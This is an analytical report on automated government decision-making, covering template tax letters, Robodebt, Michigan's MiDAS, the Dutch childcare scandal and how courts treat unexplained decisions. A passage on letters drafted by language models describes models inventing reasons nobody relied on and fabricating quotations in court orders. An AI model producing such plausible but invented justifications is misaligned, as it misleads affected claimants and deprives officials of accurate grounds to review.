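One Reddit user described a friend who was refused a visa to change planes in Canada. The friend expected to spend about four hours there and had reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stay. The refusal letter cited the regulation that requires visitors to show they will leave, and described his finances as insufficient for the purpose of his travel. The user asked, "Is this not enough?" The letter was more specific than the one in the back-pay example because it named a legal rule and a relevant fact. But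 it did not specify how much money would have been enough or mention the four hours. Other users responded to refusals like this with guesses and practical tips, such as proving that one owns property or adding a letter from an employer.

Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts, but only about 5 per cent belonged to the three topics specific to visitor visas. Reddit users are not a representative sample of applicants, and the researchers did not see the files behind the refusals. The officer in the transit case may have had a sound reason that the friend did not pass on. Still, the posts show that some applicants could not tell from the stated ground what they needed to prove.

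The department's other tools may make generic reasons more likely. Since 2018, officers have used Chinook, a tool built on Microsoft Excel that condenses application files to speed up decisions. Immigration lawyers complained that some officers relied on the condensed version and on standard refusal text. The department answers that Chinook is not artificial intelligence and does not make decisions. That may be right, but using a spreadsheet can result in letters that don't reflect the applicant's file, just as using a language model can.

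### The letter nobody meant to send

The applicants in New Zealand and Canada had received decisions, but in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax case, the Federal Court of Australia had to determine whether a template letter was a decision at all.

Joseph Pintarich had filed several years of tax returns late. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent him a statement of account for A$1,156,787.72, about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest. The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, who discussed it with both men by phone.

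They understood the agreement differently. Pintarich recalled Celantano saying that if he paid by February, "it will all be over and done with". Celantano noted that Pintarich should pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest. Pintarich asked for the arrangement in writing so he could show his bank.

Celantano typed the details into a computer template for bulk letters. The resulting letter said that the tax office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and that this "payout figure" included estimated interest. The sum was only about $17,000 more than the tax, so almost all the interest seemed to have been waived. Pintarich borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later refused to waive the interest and told him that it had sent the letter in error. In 2016 it waived part of the interest.

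In court, Celantano could not explain how the sentence about interest had got into the letter. He had not read the letter before it went out. He said there were "hundreds of template letters around" and the sentence should not have been in this one. He also testified that he had made no decision about the interest, because he wrongly thought he needed a senior colleague's approval to waive more than $75,000.

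Pintarich argued that the letter had already waived the interest, so the office could not decide the question again. All three appeal judges agreed with his reading of the letter, but he lost by two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that for there to be a decision to waive interest, somebody must reach a conclusion through a mental process, and that conclusion must be expressed outwardly. Celantano had concluded that Pintarich could have more time to pay, but neither he nor anyone else had reached a conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision to waive it.

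This view has some merit. The statute allowed the office to waive interest only on certain grounds, and no official had considered whether those grounds applied. Under the opposite view, an official could give away more than $300,000 of public money by choosing the wrong template.

Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the court should ask whether the letter came from the office's normal work and whether outsiders would understand it as a decision. Celantano had the authority to decide, was handling this request, and deliberately had the letter sent. To Kerr, it was as if Celantano had dictated a letter, received a faulty version from the typist and signed it without checking. If an authority could disown such a letter by pointing to what its officer had privately thought, people could not rely on official correspondence. Kerr also found it artificial for the office to stand by the part of the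 letter about time to pay while denying that the part about interest was a decision.

The typist comparison may be too generous to the tax office. Its officer could neither change the text nor see the letter before it went out, according to the office's own response to the case, reported in the trade publication Accountants Daily. The office relied on the fact that nobody had thought about the mistake, although it had designed a process in which nobody could catch it.

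The majority thought such a situation was unlikely to arise often, but Kerr doubted this because officials increasingly work with automated systems. The tax office used the same template 82,217 times in the year to October 2018. That figure does not measure how many letters misled people, but one ambiguous sentence in the template could affect many recipients. The office replaced the wording and promised to review all its letters on payment plans. It also advised taxpayers to read a letter in light of all the facts, but that is hard when the relevant fact is what an officer was thinking.

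### Laws that treat a computer's act as official

Australia's highest court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, calls this a missed opportunity to reconsider what counts as a decision when authorities use automated processes. If courts always required a mental process for a decision, many automated decisions would have no legal standing. The claimant in the back-pay case could argue that nobody had decided to cut the award, but the agency could reply that there was therefore no decision to challenge, leaving the claimant worse off.

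Legislatures have dealt with the problem by authorising computers to act for officials. Huggins cites a 2017 list of 29 Australian provisions, covering 11 federal agencies, that allow computers to make decisions on behalf of the responsible officer. In the United Kingdom, some taxpayers had argued that notices and penalties from HM Revenue and Customs were invalid because a computer had issued them rather than an officer. Parliament responded with section 103 of the Finance Act 2020, which applies retrospectively and allows the department to do by computer anything that tax legislation empowers an officer to do. The Social Security Act 1998 already contained a similar rule for British benefits.

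A law of this kind would have weakened the argument that Pintarich's letter had no legal effect because no officer had reached a conclusion. A court would still have had to decide whether the tax office was bound by a letter it had not intended to send.

These laws make the decision valid but do not explain it. If a computer validly cut the back-pay award, it is pointless to ask what an official had in mind, so the authority has to find the reasons in its records of the data and the programmed rule.

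### Letters drafted by language models

Language models remove one limit of the menu. They can write a different letter for each person and mention facts for which no template has a field. For the back-pay claim, a model with access to the file might produce this:

> We know that you have recently moved home, and that your employer paid you 400 in March, which included money for work you did earlier. We have looked carefully at your circumstances and at the information from your employer. Taking all of this into account, we have decided that your award for March will be 400.

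This letter passes the earlier check, because it would be false if the agency sent it to almost anyone else. But it does not give the reason for the decision. The claimant cannot learn from it that the agency counted back pay as March earnings, under which rule, or how it got from 600 to 400. The letter also mentions the irrelevant house move, so the claimant might reasonably conclude that moving cost them 200.

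An official reviewing a machine-drafted letter therefore also needs to ask whether the award would be different without each fact the letter mentions, and which rule connects those facts to the amount. She can answer both questions without knowing how a language model works, as long as she has the file and knows benefit law.

A draft may also give a reason that nobody relied on. The model might write that the agency treated the 400 as regular earnings because the claimant's contract provides for monthly pay, when nobody had looked at the contract. This would be as wrong as telling someone that food is not essential, and much more believable. It would also be harder to find out how often this happened if the model worded every letter differently. Journalists could count the New Zealand letters because each one carried the same code, and the model's letters may have nothing similar to count.

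An agency could reduce these risks by having an official confirm a short record of the facts, the rule and the calculation. The model would then put only that record into plain language, and anyone could compare the letter with the record. A model might be very useful for this, for example turning a farmer's 15 pages into one. But the agency would save less time, because an official would still have to work out the reasons.

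Fluent drafts have already misled people with legal training. Pasquale cites orders that the staff of two American federal judges drafted with generative AI. The orders misquoted state law, referred to people who had no part in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants. Benefit officials often have less legal training than a judge's staff, and may have only a few minutes for each case.

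### Whether an official can delegate the thinking

Nevada's employment department planned to use a Google language model in appeals over unemployment benefits. As Pasquale describes the plan, the model would read the hearing transcript and the documents, write an analysis, and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee would review the recommendation and either sign or revise it. The department expected this to cut the time needed for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

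Five minutes is not enough to read the evidence. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so a one-hour hearing produces about 9,000 words. At 250 words a minute, reading the transcript alone would take 36 minutes. A referee who had conducted the hearing would remember some of it but still have to check the draft's quotations and dates against the record. The plan also made disagreement more troublesome than agreement, because the department would investigate each discrepancy. This could expose faults in the model, but referees might feel that they were being investigated themselves.

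Mistakes at this stage would be hard to undo. Experts quoted in the press warned that a Nevada court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's. Pasquale thinks this concern applies mainly to disputed facts and witness credibility. If the model misread a transcript and the referee signed the draft, the claimant might be unable to overturn the false finding.

Pasquale's objection goes beyond such mistakes. He argues that a decision-maker cannot delegate the duty to consider a person's case, and he bases this on *Tickner v Chapman*, the Australian case of the minister who relied on a summary. The minister had to consider representations about land that a group of First Nations women regarded as sacred. Justice Burchett accepted that staff could help the minister find out what the documents contained, but held that he had to weigh them himself. Justice Kiefel reasoned that a minister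 who read only a summary was considering somebody else's view of the representations. She also required him to appreciate who was making them. By the same reasoning, a referee who reads only the model's draft has not considered the appeal.

One possible defence of machine-drafted reasons is that judges have always let clerks draft for them. Pasquale replies that a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world they have experienced, whereas a language model only predicts text. This is the weaker of his two replies, because it depends on a disputed account of what these models do, and a draft can be legally sound however the model produced it. His stronger reply does not depend on the model's quality. Where the law requires decision-makers to consider the arguments personally, even an excellent clerk's summary would not be enough.

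The duty has limits. *Tickner* concerned a statute that gave the task to the minister, and many benefit laws let authorities delegate decisions widely. Pasquale notes that American law puts more emphasis on explaining a decision than on considering it, so the argument may have less legal force in Nevada than in Australia. He does not expect a minister to read all of a 700-page submission, as long as the minister considers the main arguments. He also accepts automation for simple, low-stakes decisions, such as issuing a fishing licence online, if a person is available to hear an appeal. Calculating a monthly benefit may be just as simple, but the stakes are much higher for someone who needs the money for rent.

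The law professor Adam Samaha, whose argument Pasquale discusses, partly defends rubber-stamping. He argues that approving decisions without much thought can sometimes keep their quality acceptable without using too many resources, and that it can be the best available response when officials have too much work or the law demands a signature that adds little.

An example with invented figures shows the strength of this defence. An office with 1,000 appeals and 3,000 working hours can spend three hours on each appeal. If referees approved drafts in 900 easy appeals after five minutes each, they would use 75 hours and could spend more than 29 hours, instead of three, on each of the 100 difficult ones.

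But this works only if the office can tell which appeals are easy. Claimants appeal because they dispute something, which may be a fact that the draft gets wrong. The back-pay claim would look easy because it involves a single payment, a simple formula and correct arithmetic. Nevada's plan, as Pasquale describes it, was also meant to speed up rulings, but it included no commitment to spend the time saved on harder cases. Samaha's defence therefore suits undisputed first decisions better than appeals.

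Samaha has considered "thoughtfulness audits" to find out whether officials think about what they sign, but he doubts them because rubber-stamping is hard to define and prove, the audits cost money, and the people who want them often lack the power to impose them. An agency could avoid some of the difficulty by testing only whether referees check drafts against the file. It could insert a false date or an invented quotation into a few drafts, see whether referees corrected it, and remove any remaining errors before the rulings went out. Repeatedly signing the false drafts would show that a referee had not compared them with the file, though passing the test would not prove that the referee had properly considered the claimant's arguments.

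## Benefit debts that officials could not justify

Public authorities in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands told large numbers of people to repay benefits when they owed nothing, or far less than the authority claimed. In all three places, software helped to select or decide the cases. Anyone who opened a file and asked for a payslip could see some of the errors. Others were visible only to someone comparing many cases, or came from how the authority interpreted the law.

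### Income averaging in Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, popularly called Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. Catherine Holmes led a public inquiry into it, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the inquiry's overview of its findings.

Under Australian law, a person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight. Employers gave the tax office only a total for the year, or for a period they specified. For years, the department had compared these totals with people's own declarations, and officials used to review about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases annually. They checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. For Robodebt, the department planned to process 866,857 discrepancies from three past years with as little work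 by officials as possible. If someone did not reply, could not explain the discrepancy or agreed with the employer's total, the software divided the total evenly among the fortnights.

Suppose a woman is out of work for the first half of a year and claims benefit. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns 26,000 in the second half. The software spreads her earnings over the whole year:

26,000 ÷ 26 fortnights = 1,000 per fortnight.

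Suppose also that the benefit is 600 a fortnight, less half of any earnings, as in the back-pay claim. She had no earnings while she was claiming, so she was entitled to the full 600. On the averaged figure she was entitled to only 600 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 100, so the software finds an overpayment of 500 in each of the 13 fortnights:

13 × 500 = 6,500.

The department often added a penalty of 10 per cent, which would bring the demand to 7,150. She owes nothing.

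As in the back-pay claim, the money is real but the software has assigned it to the wrong period. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns exactly 1,000 every fortnight, but almost nobody on these benefits who had earnings had completely stable ones. The social policy scholar Peter Whiteford found this when he analysed government data for the Commission, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

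The software also had ordinary bugs. For example, it sometimes counted the same earnings twice because an employer's name appeared in two forms. But software without bugs would still have billed the woman for 6,500. The main fault lay with the organisation, which adopted a rule that contradicted the statute. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit policy, warned that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change.

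### What recipients had to prove and what staff could do

Robodebt made recipients disprove a debt, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier, where previously an official had to find evidence of it. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had since closed. Some letters went to old addresses. Some recipients who did log on confirmed the earnings total from their employer because it was correct, with no warning that the software would then average it across fortnights in which they had not worked. By 27 January 2017, this averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those in the online scheme, according to the department's figures.

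The debt notices did not explain the calculation. One sentence would have been enough for the woman in the example:

> We assumed that you earned 1,000 in every fortnight of the year, including the 13 in which you told us you earned nothing.

She could have answered that without understanding any software, but she might have needed help getting proof from her employer, and the department had made help hard to get. Staff who designed the letters deliberately left out the compliance division's phone number so that people would respond online. The department also told compliance officers to direct people to the website.

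In January 2017 a long-serving benefits worker told a journalist that the system was producing wrong debts. According to report extracts in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the worker also said that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that the person or employer had already supplied. The responsible minister, Alan Tudge, dictated a response in less than 15 minutes that did not address the wrong debts. The department publicly said the claims were incorrect, but later introduced a manual check. Another worker, Colleen Taylor, warned the department that year that "we should not be the ones stealing from our customers", according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt saga shows need for frank and fearless public service*.

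Front-line officials could therefore see the error, and some did. An officer looking at the woman's case needed only the date she started work to spot it. But because the officer was told not to check earlier evidence, the review would have been nominal under the British regulator's draft criteria.

Putting an official in the process was not enough by itself to ensure that debts were accurate. In 2015 the department ran a pilot and a manual version in which officials handled the cases, but the officials still relied on the employer's total if a person did not respond. Only about 40 per cent of people in the pilots made contact. The Royal Commission concluded from the pilot that 60 per cent of the planned reviews would probably lead to inaccurate debts. That would be about 520,000 reviews if the rate applied to all 866,857 discrepancies. The department still launched the online system without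 properly evaluating the pilot.

### Reviewers who found the error

People who disputed a debt could ask the department to review it. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran its internal reviews in 2017, agreed at the Commission's hearings that averaging could give inaccurate figures, as The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023) reports. But the department considered tax office data reliable enough when staff could not reach an employer. An internal reviewer who shared that view would repeat the original mistake.

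Several members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which was independent of the department, cancelled debts because an average cannot prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) reports that some people had already won by February 2017. The department corrected those cases by finding other evidence and kept averaging other people's income. The law required it to pay due regard to relevant tribunal decisions. It could have appealed if it thought they were wrong, but an appeal would have risked a more authoritative ruling against averaging. The tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions, so other recipients and their advisers could not easily learn that challenges to averaging had succeeded.

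The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, also had a chance to stop the scheme. In April 2017 he reported that its rules accurately reflected the law. Officials had falsely told his office that the department changed the proposal after the 2014 legal warning.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Serena Wilson, an official at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It also found that Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officials preparing the original proposal for Cabinet. The Commission classed both people's conduct as serious corruption and cleared the other four people it had investigated. It did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because important admissions from its investigation could not be used in criminal proceedings.

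The government changed the scheme only after two recipients went to the Federal Court in 2019. Its most senior legal adviser concluded that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned steadily, and in November the government stopped raising debts on averages alone. By Carney's count, the scheme had raised 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people, and the government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion, about A$2,200 per debt. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation.

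The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It criticised officials for introducing the scheme hastily, and some of them for defending it dishonestly. It also criticised the Ombudsman and the tribunal for failing to stop it. The criticism of the tribunal is somewhat harsh on members who had identified the central mistake, because they could decide only the cases in front of them.

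### Automatic fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. It searched claimants' records for discrepancies, decided whether claimants had committed fraud, and collected the money by intercepting tax refunds and taking part of their wages. MiDAS used logic trees, which are series of fixed questions. It was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", according to the federal court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020).

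After flagging a claim, the software sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire to return within ten days. One question asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information to get benefits. The questionnaire did not explain why the agency was suspicious, and some of the people the agency accused never received one, as the Eastern District of Michigan found. Certain answers led automatically to a finding of fraud. According to a later appeal judgment published by FindLaw, failing to reply did too. The software then issued a notice of the finding and began collection.

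In a hypothetical case, a claimant reports earning 300 in her last week at work, while her former employer reports 500. She has moved, so the questionnaire goes to her old address. Ten days later, the software records fraud. The file contains a discrepancy of 200 and an unanswered questionnaire, neither of which shows that she lied. An official could have seen this by asking what evidence there was of intent. The employer might have included holiday pay, or she might have made an innocent mistake and owe a small amount.

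Officials could carry out every stage in the software except generating the questionnaire, and the software marked any stage it completed automatically as "batch". The agency could therefore see from its own records which findings nobody had considered. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024) reports that the state later acknowledged it had failed to have a person double-check the computer's conclusions. As with Robodebt, the software applied a bad rule that its owner had given it. The agency had decided to treat silence as proof of fraud and to send the results without review.

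The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's automated system wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud between 2013 and 2015, and its error rate reached 93 per cent (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The agency later reviewed more than 62,000 fraud penalties that people had not appealed. It reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70 per cent, refunded $20.8 million, and upheld some 18,000 (WKAR, 2017, *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M*).

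The second review also shows that an authority can learn little from a lack of appeals. None of those 44,000 people had appealed, even though the agency could not defend its finding in any of their cases. Many may not have known how to appeal. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given people proper notice of the accusations, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

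Claimants sued in 2015. The state agreed to pay $20 million in October 2022, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. About 3,000 people were to share the money, an average of roughly $6,700 each before legal fees. The settlement was meant to compensate for losses beyond those covered by earlier refunds. Some claimants had lost their homes or gone bankrupt after the agency took their money.

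### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays a benefit that covers part of parents' childcare costs. During the 2010s it wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud, cancelled their benefits and demanded thousands of euros back with interest, according to Ranchordás and Scarcella in *Automated Government for Vulnerable Citizens*. Many of the families were already poor, and some lost their homes. The discriminatory algorithm often blamed for the scandal explains only part of it.

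The authority used a self-learning model to score claims for the risk of fraud. Dual nationality was one of the characteristics that raised a family's score. Cofone recounts in *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning* that officials who reviewed the flagged claims received no information about why the score was high. An official who saw only these files could not reliably notice the discrimination and had little basis for resisting the suggestion that something was wrong with the claim. The model did not select every family that was investigated, because the authority also investigated whole groups of parents who had used the same childcare agency.

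How much a family had to repay depended on a strict reading of the law. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves, and the authority took the view that those who could not prove they had paid their full share were entitled to nothing. Suppose childcare costs 10,000 a year, of which the benefit covers 9,000 and the parents owe 1,000. They can prove that they paid 800. On the strict reading, they have to repay all 9,000 because of a missing 200. On a proportional reading, they have shown that 98 per cent of the costs were paid and can keep 98 per cent of the benefit:

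0.98 × 9,000 = 8,820.

They would then repay 180. Neither calculation uses the risk score. If the authority had chosen families by lottery, it would still have demanded 9,000 from those it chose, but immigrant families would have borne less of the burden. If it had kept the model but interpreted the law proportionally, it would still have discriminated in whom it checked, but the typical family with a small gap in its records would have owed a small sum.

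A front-line official could see without technical knowledge that 9,000 was a harsh penalty for a missing 200. But the official could not easily have called it unlawful, because the Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, accepted the strict reading for years, until October 2019. The legal rule, as the authority and the court interpreted it, therefore contributed much more to the problem here than in Australia, where the department ignored a statute that protected recipients.

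Missing documents made these demands hard to contest. Some parents who asked for their files received pages that were mostly blacked out, and the authority did not always give courts the complete file. If the parents in the example learn from a letter only that their evidence is insufficient, neither they nor an official who takes over an incomplete file can tell whether the parents failed to send a receipt, the authority lost it, or the authority counted a payment in the wrong year. The official could still notice that documents were missing and refuse to confirm the debt until somebody found them, though this takes some courage in an office looking for fraud.

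In December 2020, a Dutch parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice. It held ministers, officials, Parliament and the courts responsible, and the government resigned the following month.

### Simple rules that nobody outside could see

Most of the harm in these three cases came from simple rules, although much of the debate about public-sector algorithms concerns models that nobody can understand. Robodebt divided annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly income. MiDAS treated an unanswered letter as fraud. The strict Dutch reading of the law would have had the same effect in an office with no computers. The only model that was hard to explain was the one that selected Dutch families for checks. A law that allowed only simple, interpretable software would have permitted both Robodebt and MiDAS.

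Defenders of transparency can answer that a simple rule helps only the people who can see it. Carney points out that the Australian government kept the details of its method secret, so recipients could not tell how their debts had arisen. Publishing the averaging rule in 2015, with an example like the one above, would have let welfare advisers and lawyers challenge it before the first large mailing. But lawyers, tribunal members and the department's own staff repeatedly explained the rule to people inside the department, who continued to use it. An explanation could help only if it reached someone with both the power and the will to stop the scheme.

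Automation made the simple rules more dangerous. Officials had reviewed about 20,000 Australian cases a year, but from September 2016 the online system sent 20,000 notifications a week. An official who wrongly averaged people's earnings would have harmed perhaps a few dozen people before a colleague or a tribunal intervened, whereas the software could repeat the error tens of thousands of times before the first appeal was heard.

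Opacity can still do harm in these cases. Even if every letter had been clear and every demand proportionate, the Dutch authority would have had to compare scores across many families, or inspect the model, to discover the effect of dual nationality.

### Reforms and where they stand in 2026

The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in Australian government services. It said that people should have a clear route to review, departmental websites should explain automated decisions in plain language, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit such systems. Because the department had ignored warnings, the Commission recommended that it consult front-line staff when designing programmes, respond to their feedback, and tell senior officials about important tribunal decisions.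 It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish significant first-instance decisions on social security.

Services Australia, which replaced the Department of Human Services, says the government accepted 56 recommendations, fully or in principle, in November 2023. Carney finds that the government has largely completed the repairs to review and accountability. He thinks that individuals now have adequate ways to correct their own cases, but that the reforms do much less about faults affecting everyone, and that a future scheme could still keep its method secret. This gap is serious because tribunal members could already correct individual debts under Robodebt.

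The government does not yet have a general framework for automated decisions. It consulted on one from November 2024 to January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025), and in July 2026 it gave the Attorney-General the task of leading the work (iTnews, *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*). Some narrower rules already apply. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2026), which is guidance for officials who prepare legislation, states that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision under an Act. A department would therefore have to ask Parliament for permission to automate such decisions, but Parliament could grant it without examining the rule the software applies.

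From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law will also require organisations, including federal agencies, to describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The privacy regulator, the OAIC, consulted on this duty in its *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026). Robodebt recipients might have learned from a general description that a computer compared their income with tax data, but the woman in the example would not have learned that it had counted 1,000 in earnings for a fortnight when she earned nothing.

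Kate Chaney, an independent member of Parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 that goes further. It would require agencies to disclose where they use automated decisions, let people override high-risk ones, and provide a fast review (Kate Chaney MP, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026). *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (Kate Chaney MP, 2026) reports that the government was unlikely to support the bill because it was preparing its own rules.

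Chaney's main example is a recent case in which, by her account, officials could not override an algorithm's decisions on older Australians' aged care funding for most of a year, even when the results were wrong. After complaints and pressure from the Senate, the government allowed overrides, but only where a result was "clearly incorrect". How useful overrides are will depend on who has to show that a result is clearly incorrect, and on whether they can see how the algorithm reached it. If applicants have to show this with only the final classification, they will be in a similar position to Robodebt recipients.

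Michigan switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, when the problems became apparent. In December 2023, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) announced that the state would replace the whole system. Carr reports that the state hired Deloitte to build the replacement and aimed to have it running by 2025. The claimants' lawyers also wanted legislation requiring public review of such systems, which new software does not provide.

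The Netherlands changed its benefits law in 2020 so that the tax authority can reduce a recovery that would be unreasonably harsh. An official handling the claim with the missing 200 can now legally demand less than 9,000. The government also offered at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. Separately, the data protection authority found the software's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021.

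## What courts do when an authority cannot explain its decision

Suppose the back-pay claimant goes to court, and nobody at the agency can say why the award fell from 600 to 400. Courts can respond in several ways and often combine them.

| Response | What the claimant gains | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Annul the decision and send it back | The cut no longer stands | The agency can make the same cut again with better reasons |
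| Order disclosure | The payroll entry and the rule the software applied | The award stays at 400 until the claimant shows what is wrong |
| Put the burden of proof on the agency | The full 600, unless the agency proves that the 400 was March earnings | Whether the software treats other people's back pay correctly |
| Refuse reasons supplied only later | Protection against a new ground halfway through the case | The agency may be free to use that ground in a new decision |
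| Decide the case afresh | The correct amount, with the court's own reasons | Why the software went wrong |

A fresh decision by the court is usually the most useful response for a claimant who is behind with the rent, because they need the missing 200 more than an explanation. A charity that wants to know how the software treats everyone's back pay would learn more from disclosure. But the court's choice depends mostly on what the country's law allows.

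### One unexplained tax bill in several countries

In a comparative study in the *Italian Journal of Public Law*, Zußner, Wang and lawyers from other countries discuss an invented taxpayer, Mrs Lupin. She has to pay more tax and a penalty because a program flagged her, and the tax office cannot explain why. She argues that her income and her tax were the same in 2021 and 2022.

In Austria, the Federal Finance Court would establish the facts itself, decide what the taxpayer owes and give its own reasons. It could not adopt the result of the tax office's program without examining it, but neither the court nor the taxpayer could make the office explain what the program had done.

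A German tax court would also set the correct amount, but because it has a duty to investigate the facts, it would first direct the tax office to give detailed reasons and a breakdown of the calculation. It would then go through Mrs Lupin's accounts and ask her for evidence on any disputed items. The fraud allegation would be handled separately. The office would have to prove it beyond reasonable doubt, and the program's flag would have no weight as evidence.

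Leonardo Parona, who covers EU law, expects the Court of Justice to annul a comparable decision by an EU institution for lack of reasons. The institution would then have to decide again, explain how the program works and give adequate reasons for any new penalty.

Suppose the demand was for 3,000 and Mrs Lupin owes nothing. The Austrian and German courts would end the dispute by ruling that she owes nothing, even if the program remained unexplained. Annulment under EU law would also remove the 3,000 and might get her an explanation, but she could receive a second demand and have to sue again. A Dutch court could compromise by annulling the decision and setting a deadline for a new one, or by letting the tax office repair its reasons during the appeal.

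The British contributor, Gordon Anthony, expects a court to quash the demand and leave the tax office to decide again. He is right about judicial review, but a taxpayer with an ordinary assessment would normally do better in the tax tribunal, which can set the amount itself.

French tax courts can cancel or reduce a tax bill themselves. They would rule for Mrs Lupin, because the tax office cannot prove its correction with an unexplained flag. But when the office assesses tax on its own initiative, typically because the taxpayer filed no return, the taxpayer bears the burden of proof and could lose even if the office used the same program.

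Xixin Wang expects a Chinese court to quash the demand too. Mrs Lupin could go directly to court, or first ask the next higher tax authority, which can consider whether the demand was reasonable as well as lawful. Wang argues partly by analogy with a rule that officials must check an offence recorded by a traffic camera before they use it to punish a driver. How courts would apply this to tax software is uncertain. *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, Ferrari Zumbini's concluding chapter of the study, reports no case in which a Chinese citizen has obtained information in court about a public authority's algorithm.

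All these answers are lawyers' predictions about a hypothetical case in which everyone agrees that the tax office has no explanation. Real tax offices rarely admit that they have no explanation, and usually offer one once a taxpayer sues.

### Reasons that arrive after the lawsuit

In *Case 2*, Zußner, Wang and the study's other contributors (2026) also considered how courts would treat such late explanations. In this hypothetical case, Ms Tramp applies for a licence to sell newspapers and maps from a kiosk. The local authority refuses because an AI program gave a negative opinion, but tells her only that a licence would be against the public interest. During the trial, the authority offers reasons written by a human.

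The EU's courts would probably reject these reasons, because people need reasons early enough to decide whether to sue. Chinese courts cannot uphold a decision on evidence that the authority collected afterwards. A Dutch court could overlook the defect if it had not disadvantaged Ms Tramp. Italian courts have accepted explanatory notes about automated decisions, but they would probably not uphold the refusal if the note's reasons differed from those behind the original decision.

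German law allows an authority to supply missing reasons later, provided that they are the considerations that actually led to the decision. This is hard to do when software weighed the factors, because the authority has to find out what the software did and cannot just write a plausible justification. German law does not currently allow software to make discretionary decisions, but the German contributors also consider what would happen if it did. If the program was too opaque for the authority to give reasons, they think the court would forbid the authority to use it when deciding Ms Tramp's case again. A person would then have to make the new decision, or the authority would at least have to use better software.

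In the United States, an agency may elaborate on its original reason for a decision but may not provide a new one. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) cites a 2020 Supreme Court judgment for this rule. The Court reasoned in part that litigants should not have to contest reasons that keep changing.

The back-pay claim shows the difference. Suppose the original letter mentioned only "a change in earnings". If the agency explains in court that the earnings were 400 in back pay, which it counts in the month of payment, it is elaborating on its original reason. If it argues instead that the claimant has too much in savings, it is giving a new reason. A court that refuses to consider the savings has not ruled that they are irrelevant, so the agency may be able to raise them in a new decision, which the claimant can then answer properly.

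Ferrari Zumbini describes English law as allowing authorities to add reasons during litigation. Lord Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, gives a narrower account in *AI and Public Law* (2025), a lecture to government lawyers. He says English courts resist new reasons, especially if no record from the time of the decision supports them, but have been more flexible where the authority originally gave no reasons. Sales thinks courts should be more willing to accept late explanations of automated decisions, since giving reasons immediately may slow the system down.

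That argument has some force for a complicated model, but little for a benefit calculator, which could print its inputs and the rule in a fraction of a second. Sales also wants courts to be careful with reasons given after the decision when the official responsible for a system cannot personally explain its result.

### When nobody can prove what happened

The burden of proof matters most when evidence is missing. Suppose the law assigns back pay to the months in which it was earned, but the employer has closed, the payslip is lost, and the payroll feed shows an unlabelled payment of 400. The award stays at 400 if the claimant has to prove that the money was back pay, but returns to 600 if the agency has to prove that the claimant earned it in March.

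Sales suggests moving the burden to the authority when there are signs of a fault affecting many people. The authority would then have to explain how the system works and what results it produces beyond the claimant's own case. He argues that the authority, unlike the claimant, has this information. Courts already reason like this elsewhere. In a 2023 case about a development in the Bahamas, a campaign group said that it could not continue if it had to provide security for its opponent's legal costs. The court rejected this argument because the group had given no information about whether its supporters could pay.

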